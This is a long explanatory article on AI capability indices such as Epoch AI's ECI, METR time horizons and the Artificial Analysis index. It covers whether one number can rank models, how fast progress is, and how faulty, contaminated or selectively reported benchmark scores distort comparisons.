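GPT-6 Astra is therefore ahead overall, but a software company might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1. Astra's scores in the two fields differ by only 6 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the general scale. A single score is thus less useful for choosing between two current models than for comparing a new model with one from two years earlier.

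The field scores may also understate how specialised models are. Each field's scale, like the general one, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, although the two models are near opposite ends of the Claudiness component. Even if GPT-5's lead is much larger in mathematics than in software engineering, it will be 20 points on both scales.

### General ability or model size?

The common factor might mainly reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks openly available models. In the standard analysis, the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Psychologists' methods don't allow for model size because people have no equivalent.

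Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities, and its abilities affect its test scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on tests it hadn't seen better than methods based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size. This doesn't make the general factor an illusion, because a buyer can still use a number that tracks size if larger models are better at most things. But that number reflects the resources used to build a model, and the buyer may learn little from it about the model's skills.

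*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much more detailed data from the same leaderboard, covering more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. It compared six ideas about the abilities behind those answers. In the table, a lower fit error means that an idea reproduced the links between questions better. The prediction score shows how well the idea predicted answers left out of the calculation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

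| What lies behind the answers | Fit error | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six abilities that all depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated special ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six related special ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

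The researchers preferred the fifth idea, which did well on both measures. A single ability did nearly as well, so a one-number index loses relatively little information. None of the six was fully adequate, because some questions remained linked in ways that neither the general ability nor the benchmark they came from could explain.

The general ability rose steadily with a model's size, but most of the special abilities didn't. The one for following instructions depended mainly on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training, and some of that tuning was associated with worse results on a test of reasoning about stories. The researchers also estimated that differences between the people and groups who submitted the models accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, roughly twice as much as differences in the models' basic design.

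When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability instead of average score, the order stayed similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but it changed a great deal at the top. Of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. Many entries on this leaderboard are slightly altered copies of the same few models, so the top scores were probably very close to begin with. The result may not apply to commercial frontier models, but it is a good reason not to make much of first place on a long leaderboard.

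### People don't fit on the line

The strongest evidence against a single scale comes from comparing people and AI models on the same tests. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many AI models do well on GPQA and struggle with ARC-AGI.

The ECI formula can't represent a person who beats a model on ARC-AGI but loses to it on GPQA. It places both on a single scale and gives whichever has the higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark.

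In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a version of the index with four abilities instead of one, and included nine groups of people as test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. Their version gives each benchmark a weight for each ability and puts the sum of the weighted abilities into the S-shaped curve, so strength in one ability can still make up for weakness in another. They also tried a version in which a benchmark required all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

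Even the additive version didn't give a consistent answer from the scores alone. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and that a new model is usually better than its predecessor. Both are reasonable, but the four abilities depend partly on them.

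The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- On *fluid intelligence*, which is mainly abstract and visual puzzles, the best models were probably above the average person but below experts.
- On *scientific knowledge and reasoning*, they were above every human group, though this may reflect how much they remember more than how well they could do research.
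- On *agentic capabilities*, which means carrying out long tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026.
- On *legacy QA*, a set of older question-and-answer tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had run those tests on the latest models.

This version predicted scores left out of the calculation far better than a single ability did, but its details are less secure. In four of the ten final runs, the human groups ended up in different places, which left the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. Whether AI had passed the average person at puzzles therefore depended on the run.

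### Deep or contingent?

None of this explains why scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI's post on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them.

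Both worlds produce almost the same benchmark data. In either one, a model's result on a test can be written roughly as

result = *x* + *e*

where *x* is the same for all of a model's tests and *e* is different for each test. In the deep world, *x* is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, it is the amount of work its developer put into everything. The correlations and the first component would be the same, and so would the ECI.

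Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from *g* as a real thing in the mind that causes the pattern, which is not. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that such a pattern can arise without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

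The two worlds do lead to different results outside the usual data. If a developer trained a model only on programming, its chemistry scores should improve in the deep world and stay about the same in the contingent one. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

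Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough. But developers might still be getting improvements in other areas, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

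A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. If the results matched the general ranking, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The post also suggests that benchmarks may get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known tests a biased sample.

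The answer matters most for work that no benchmark covers. Suppose an insurance company wants to automate a kind of claim that no developer has thought about. In a deep world, a model with an ECI of 165 would probably handle these claims better than one with an ECI of 150. The company would have little reason to expect that in a contingent world, so it would have to try both models on some of its old claims.

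## Can a tracker show how fast AI is improving?

Because Epoch AI's ECI covers several years of models, people use it to judge how fast AI is improving as well as to rank models. On the ECI, the best models have improved in roughly a straight line, with a bend upwards in 2024. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, models from the same years have improved exponentially. The METR graph therefore suggests much faster progress than the ECI graph, although both describe much the same facts.

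### Order, steps and ratios

How much a number can tell us about speed depends on its scale.

| Scale | Example | What it lets you say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | A is better than B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | The step from A to B is as large as the step from B to C |
| Ratio | Minutes | B is twice as long as A |

An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has both equal steps and a true zero.

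Progress accelerates when later steps are larger than earlier ones over the same length of time. Comparing the sizes of steps requires at least an interval scale. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 40. The second step is twice the first, which looks like acceleration. If we plot the logarithm (base 2) of each score, we get 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, which is steady progress. If we plot 100 − 100/score, we get 90, 95 and 97.5, which is a slowdown. All three versions put the models in the same order, so if we know only the order, we can't choose between them.

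Benchmark scores are a ratio scale for counting correct answers, but people usually want to know about the ability behind the answers. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of two people who score 6/10 and 4/10 on a maths test. The first has 50% more correct answers, but nobody would say that person is 50% better at maths.

### How METR measures a time horizon

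METR's measure starts with people. They attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *α* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, but it uses the logarithm of human working time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty directly, while Epoch AI has to infer it.

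Take an invented model with a horizon of five hours and a fairly typical-looking curve:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |

This model's "80% horizon" is only one hour. It fails half the time on five-hour jobs, so "five hours" is not the length of job someone could safely hand over.

Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic has released several stronger models since then. The 719-minute estimate was already near the top of METR's range, where uncertainty grows quickly.

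The human times also depend on who is doing the tasks. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the outsiders it hired. A "two-hour task" could therefore take other people one hour or four. Lewis thinks this affects the level of the trend line more than its direction, because slower people would lengthen all the horizons by roughly the same factor.

The 50% horizon also needs careful handling because it can fall when a model makes fewer mistakes. If you edit Opus 4.6's results so that it passes all the short tasks it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon rises.

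METR has warned repeatedly that success on these fairly tidy tasks doesn't directly transfer to other work. People who quote the horizon often accept that warning but still use the graph as evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

### The same models on two graphs

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI's FAQ. At that rate, a gain of 15 points corresponds to about three doublings, which would turn a time horizon of one hour into eight.

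The two Opus models fit this rule fairly well. Their Epoch AI scores from August 2026 are 149.6 and 155.6, a gap of about 6 points. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.45, or 1.3 doublings, so the gap is about 4.6 points per doubling.

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to the relationship, using the units of their original capability score, *C*:

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The last column below shows this formula's results, in minutes, for four of their scores. These are estimates, not METR's measurements.

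| Model | Released | Capability score | Implied time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The step from o3 to GPT-5 makes up 13% of the total rise in the capability score but 41% of the total rise in minutes. So depending on the column, GPT-5 was a small improvement or a large one, even though the formula computes one column from the other.

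Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues' scores suggest that the later step was about twice as large, and in minutes of time horizon it was about 30 times as large. The researchers offered two explanations for the mismatch: OpenAI released more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the change felt gradual, and the scores for the earliest models are based on little data.

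Lewis thinks the minutes can't be a direct measure of ability. Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added another 426. It seems absurd that one version update improved AI more than everything from the first computers to reasoning models. Any exponential curve has this property, because the latest doubling always adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder *for them*. A child might take minutes over a multiplication that an adult remembers at once, and the adult might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. We don't usually conclude that the student is thousands of times better at maths. If Lewis is right, the exponential curve partly reflects how people work, and the logarithm of the time horizon is a better measure of ability than the time horizon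 itself.

Someone who pays for work by the hour could reasonably prefer to measure progress in minutes. An AI that can do jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to that person, however small the improvement in "intelligence". But Lewis points out that the length of jobs an AI can do is only loosely related to its value, too. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of AI's effect on programmers' speed gave results between −20% and +20%, with many caveats.

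### What makes two steps equal?

Epoch AI considers the ECI scale linear. According to its FAQ, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the ECI, as is the case with the time horizon.

Lewis replies that the steps are equal only because Epoch AI assumes a particular S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. If scores instead rose in a straight line between 0% and 100%, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second (23 points against 15). Epoch AI's data can't easily show which curve is right because, as Lewis notes, the two fit it almost equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

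Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of 0.97 with their places in the ranking.

But places in a ranking are a poor measure of speed, because they depend on how many models are released. If a company releases a much better model all at once, the top of the ranking rises by one place. If it reaches the same model through a hundred small upgrades and releases each one, the top rises by a hundred places. Lewis mainly worries that the ECI has a milder version of this problem, because its scale changes along with what it measures.

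Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and stop using old ones that no longer can. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores would keep climbing quickly, because a small improvement would move a model from a low score to a high one. The ECI formula allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but it also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores can still rank the models, but they no longer show how far apart they are in ability.

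Long tasks can make a test more sensitive without anyone intending it. When a model must get every step right, a small gain on each step becomes a much larger gain in finished tasks. GDP.pdf's all-or-nothing grading has the same effect.

A better theory might eventually settle how to measure the speed of AI progress. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers using them gave slightly different temperatures between their fixed points. Physicists later found a theory of heat that defined equal steps of temperature. AI researchers have no such theory yet, and their measures differ by much more than mercury and alcohol thermometers did.

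People can still often tell that one gap is much larger than another, even if they can't say how many times larger. Few would dispute that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Finer comparisons are harder, such as whether progress in 2025 was 1.5 or 2 times as fast as in 2023.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues tested for that kind of change. They drew two straight lines through the frontier models' scores over time, used a computer to find the date where the lines meet, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio above 2 as an acceleration.

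On real data, the lines met in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 units a year before that date to 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which was just below the threshold. By their formula, those slopes mean that time horizons doubled every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it. METR's data showed a similar change, from about seven months to four.

The near miss at 1.95 matters little, because the threshold of 2 was a round number. The test's false alarms are a bigger concern. In simulations with no acceleration, the test still found one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If you thought beforehand that a real acceleration had a 10% chance, and that the test would never miss one, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 23%. The researchers recommend the test as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

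The simulations also assumed that benchmarks got harder at a steady rate, and Lewis doubts that real ones did. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, along with many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. If the formula doesn't fully correct for that, some of the acceleration comes from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

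METR's result may not independently confirm that progress has sped up. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single actions in software, and most of the rest are longer jobs. METR's trend line bends at about the point where models could already do the single actions, so further gains had to come from the longer jobs. Progress should look faster on those jobs even if models improve at a constant rate, because every step has to succeed.

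WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration in 2024, which fits this explanation. But it is only one benchmark, and Lewis calls the whole case "far from conclusive", since steeper benchmarks would also be compatible with a real acceleration that the formula had measured correctly.

Reasoning models clearly made AI better at mathematics and programming, and two measures rose faster after these models arrived. It is much less certain that AI *in general* began to improve twice as fast, because both measures are weighted towards the subjects that reasoning models are good at.

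### New tests, lower scores

The ECI's steps may be uneven, but at least Epoch AI recalculates them all together. The Artificial Analysis index had a break in its series in January 2026, when an update cut the top score from 73 to 50, and it has had at least one more since.

On 28 May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4 on version 4.0 of its index, 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Nineteen days later, the company launched version 4.1, which replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped a fourth test and changed the weights. On the new version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.

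On GDPval-AA, a test of office work scored with Elo ratings, Opus 4.8's rating fell from 1,890 to 1,638, but its lead over GPT-5.5 shrank only from 121 points to 107.

The highest score over time is much more misleading:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
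| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

A reader who connected these points would conclude that AI made no progress in five months, even though three of the four leading models were new.

Small updates to a tracker can also change scores. Opus 5 scored 61 in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and 63 after the August update, which mainly switched to newer AI models for grading answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) says most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. That is more than twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in May.

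Artificial Analysis's version history lists four versions of its index that began in September 2026. Earlier that year, the company had held back changes to keep the index stable while developers released major models, but it then decided that staying up to date mattered more. As a result, any long series of index scores has many breaks.

Version 5.0 of the index made old and new models harder to compare because many older models didn't get a new score straight away. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* shows that only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery with a matching page had a new score when he collected them on 2 November. He therefore keeps the old scores separately and records when he collects each set. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI progress, switched to Epoch AI's method that month because the index could no longer show the years since 2023.

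### Joining the old series to the new

Statisticians who measure prices have long dealt with this problem. Shops replace old phones with new ones, so the basket of goods behind a price index has to change. The index shouldn't jump at the switch just because the new basket costs more. A standard solution is to price both baskets in the same month and use the ratio of their prices to join the two series.

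The same method works for the change from version 4.0 to 4.1, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have scores under both:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 0.914 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 60 under version 4.1. Dividing that by 0.912 gives about 66 on the old scale. Six days earlier, under version 4.0, Artificial Analysis had announced that Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model. If that model was GPT-5.5, Fable 5 had about 65 points, which is close to the converted score. On the old scale, the best score rose by about 4 points between May and June, although the best published score fell.

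The method fails when a new version changes models' scores by different amounts. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets people download it, or plans to) was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5.0, Artificial Analysis put the gap at 12 points. Joining the series so that the leader's score stays level makes the open-weight model appear to lose 9 points overnight, while keeping the open-weight model level makes the leader appear to gain 9.

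The company's separate Progress Index uses one continuous scale, but that still needs some rule for what counts as an equal step.

Price statistics are another example of how a ranking can stay the same while the distances change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied what companies charge for the use of AI models. Prices fell by about 10% a year if you follow each model's price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about 52% a year if you also account for newer models being better.

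Zhu estimated quality from benchmark scores with a method similar to the ECI's, then repeated the calculation without the benchmarks suspected of contamination (models may have seen their questions in training). The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998. But the estimated yearly fall in prices changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. Checking only the ranking would have missed this effect.

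### Old scores that move

Each new result can also shift the ECI scores of models that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI calculates all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. Epoch AI says these shifts may be slight.

They can still change the order of models that are close together. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, o3-mini was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 2.29 against 2.26 and 2.22. In Epoch AI's scores from August 2026, it was behind both, with 141.4 against 143.1 and 141.8. The two sources treat the models' reasoning settings differently, which may explain part of the change. All these gaps are well within the margin of error, so neither order can be called a mistake.

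Recalculating every score keeps a graph drawn from one set of scores consistent from end to end. But comparing scores from different sets can mislead. If a journalist compares a new model's score today with an old model's score saved last year, the difference may reflect the recalculation as well as progress.

On Globaia's dashboard, the best score rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Globaia asks whether "the November jump" is the start of a steeper climb, but Epoch AI also changed its statistical method that month. Before reading much into the jump, one should check how the new method scores the models from September and October.

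The dashboard also states that AI capability is accelerating faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. The ECI can't support that claim, even if its steps are equal, because nobody has put electricity or the steam engine on the same scale.

### What depends on the slope

A small difference in slope can make a very large difference to a forecast. Three years of progress would add about 1.06 units to Ho and colleagues' capability score at the rate from before April 2024, and 2.07 at the later rate. If their formula held, the time horizon would grow about 50-fold at the earlier rate and about 2,000-fold at the later one.

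The researchers' own forecast uses one line for the whole period, with a slope of 0.55 units a year. It gives a score of about 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it assumes whatever has driven progress so far will continue. That assumption could fail if spending on computing power slows down or if AI speeds up AI research.

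A ratio scale wouldn't remove this difficulty. Money is measured on one, with a true zero and equal steps, but a reader replying to Lewis pointed out that Anthropic's revenue, on its current trend, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

The scale also affects estimates of *why* AI is improving. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability as

*C* = *k* × log(computing power used in training) + *b*

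where *k* shows how much extra computing power helps and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single set of methods. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Reaching a given capability therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less computing power each year. But the three families gave quite different values of *k*, and the estimates ranged from no improvement at all to a factor of 50.

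In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods had contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. He added that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. If so, outsiders can't judge the speed of progress well by counting chips and have more reason to measure capability directly. Doubts about the slope of a capability index would then also apply to any rule based on that slope.

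### Leads and lags in months

One way around the problem is to measure gaps in months instead of points. To find how far one group of models trails another, you take the trailing group's best current score and look up when the leading group first reached it. This requires only the order of the scores and the dates they were reached, and it gives the gap in months, which are a good scale.

Epoch AI measures how long each model stays in first place on the ECI. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of August 2026, the second-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months. Those figures would be the same if Epoch AI stretched or squeezed its scale. But they don't prove that progress has sped up, because leads also get shorter when more companies compete or when each company releases smaller upgrades more often.

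People now often describe open-weight models by how many months they lag behind closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used Artificial Analysis's scores to put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

These estimates are compatible because one covers a broad mix of tasks and the other a single field, where a model can easily be further behind than it is overall. The estimated lag also depends on the date. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5.0 on 27 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its developer hadn't yet released it for download. The best models that people could download scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader. An open-weight lag can therefore shrink when a company releases a model it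 has already trained.

The same three-month lag can mean a large or small gap in ability. A model three months behind trails by 12 points if the leading models gain 4 points a month, but by only 3 points if they gain 1 point a month. The lag in months is more useful to a government that wants to know how long it has before anyone can download a certain capability. A company choosing a model today would learn more from comparing how well the models do the work.

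## What can be wrong with the scores before they are combined?

A lag in months, an index or a percentage is only as accurate as the benchmark scores used to calculate it, and some well-known benchmarks have had serious faults. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a popular coding benchmark were broken, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Even a flawless test gives a misleading score if a model saw the answers in training, or if its developer tested many versions and published only the highest score.

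### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix, and hidden tests then check it. Some tests check that the rest of the software still works. Programmers wrote the others to go with their own fix, so those tests may reject a different fix that works just as well.

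OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard test for new models. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

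OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers checked each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In most of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, the tests for one change to the tool pylint required a new function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

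About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, so a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. This ceiling is approximate because a model might guess the right function name, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, some of which may have tests that are too easy to pass. AGI.CLOCK listed a best AI score of 95% on SWE-bench in June 2026. If that was on the Verified version, at least 11 of the 95 points came from tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written.

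### Wrong answer keys

Mathematics benchmarks use an answer key instead of software tests, and the key can be wrong. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed 10% to be safe. The June 2026 update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across models after the update, but the ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if the old answer key had mostly marked correct answers as wrong, because such errors lower every good model's score. They matter a great deal when judging how close AI is to solving the whole test, but little when comparing models.

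For models that have only taken the old version, Epoch AI rescales the scores it uses in the ECI so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. With an error rate of 43%, a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. This correction works only if models got no credit on the faulty problems.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had similar trouble. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of its chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *HLE-Verified* repaired the exam and retested seven models. Their scores rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had been faulty. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version from the exam's makers.

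### Answers in the training data

The SWE-bench tasks and their solutions are public, and many developers train models on code from the same projects. To test what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given little more than a task's ID, produced the fix with the correct line numbers.

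GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had added such a setting around version 4.1. Because the test was faulty and the answer had leaked, a programmer who relied on the description would have failed, while a model that remembered the release notes passed. Those 31 tasks are worth 6 points on the benchmark, as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

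The questioning didn't show how much of each model's score came from memory. A model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not use it during the test. But OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, and concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's own model was among those exposed to leaked answers, which makes its criticism more credible.

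One defence is to use problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained. Epoch AI has a set of 68 mathematics problems that were all open in August 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier can't have learned the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problems solved before the models' training data ended and compare all models on the rest, though the comparison becomes less precise as fewer problems remain.

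### The replacement was faulty too

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a programmer who had audited 100 of its tasks said it was much worse than SWE-bench Verified, mainly because many of its tests barely checked the required function. In July, OpenAI came to a similar view and withdrew its recommendation.

By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. Those counts are 27% and 34% of the 731 tasks, hence the estimate of about 30%.

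Some of the faults lowered scores and others raised them. The Decoder gives the example of a task that asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. If every broken task had only rejected good work, the highest fair score would have been around 70%, but the best model had already scored 10 points above that. Dividing by a maximum, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath, therefore cannot correct these scores.

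OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers specifically for testing models, but this time it didn't name a successor. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, pointed out that companies had been choosing coding tools based on these scores.

### Tools, limits and effort

A sound test can still give one model several scores. Epoch AI compared four popular software packages for running benchmarks and found that they used different prompts and "temperatures", a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests, one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. The difference is about 12 questions out of 198, though chance may account for some of it.

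The harness matters more when a model has to use tools and work through many steps. Epoch AI says the software around the model has a "huge impact" on such tests, and that differences in set-up make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark. Scores also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model is allowed. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI allows a million per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, and makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000. A model that needed more would score zero on that problem.

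Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how two organisations run the same benchmark, GDP.pdf, differently. Artificial Analysis gives models the extracted text of each document, plus images of the pages if the model can read them. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, sends the original PDF and uses a different AI judge. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, although both appear under the name GDP.pdf.

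Many models can also "think" for longer or shorter before they answer. When Epoch AI has results for several of these effort settings, it uses the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what a model can do. Someone who pays for a cheaper setting will get worse performance. Choosing the highest score also favors lucky results. If two settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher one will be 1.7 points too high on average.

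### Twenty-seven private versions

This effect grows with the number of versions a developer can choose from. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million votes on Arena and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of that year. Developers could publish one version and keep the other scores secret. According to the paper's later conference version, one provider's 27 private tests ended with a single public model in second place.

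The researchers tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It estimated the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this benefit disappears as new votes come in. Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper that showed much larger gains, fairly pointing out that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves.

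Arena's figure of 11 points is also plausible. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the top scorer among 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. But the reply about identical copies doesn't address the problem, because the margin of error is what lets a developer gain by publishing the higher of two scores.

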